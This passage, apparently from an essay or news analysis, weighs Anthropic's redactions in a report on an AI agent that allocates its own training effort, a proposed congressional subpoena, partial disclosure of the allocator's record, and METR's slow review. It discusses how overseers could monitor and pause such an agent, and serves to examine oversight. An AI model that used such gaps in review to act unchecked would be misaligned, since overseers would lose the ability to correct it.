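Anthropic describes its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because a list of which kinds of training brought the largest gains would save a competitor many failed experiments, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the redactions protect its commercial lead and prevent outsiders from checking its claims.

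Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without competitors seeing it, which would address the company's stated objection. However, a subpoena would recover the options an agent rejected only if someone had logged them.

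A company could publish parts of its allocation record without naming the skills involved, such as the average error of its allocator's forecasts or how far the allocator's division of effort departs from a simple reference rule. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's figures unless a reviewer had checked them against the full record.

Speed is a separate problem that disclosure alone wouldn't solve. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, about 16 weeks later. If the pace of progress really has doubled, those 16 weeks brought as much improvement as 32 weeks used to. An agent that revises its training plan every ten minutes would have made about 11,000 decisions during METR's eleven-week visit. To stop a bad decision before the training run ends, a reviewer would need standing access to the record and the authority to pause the run.
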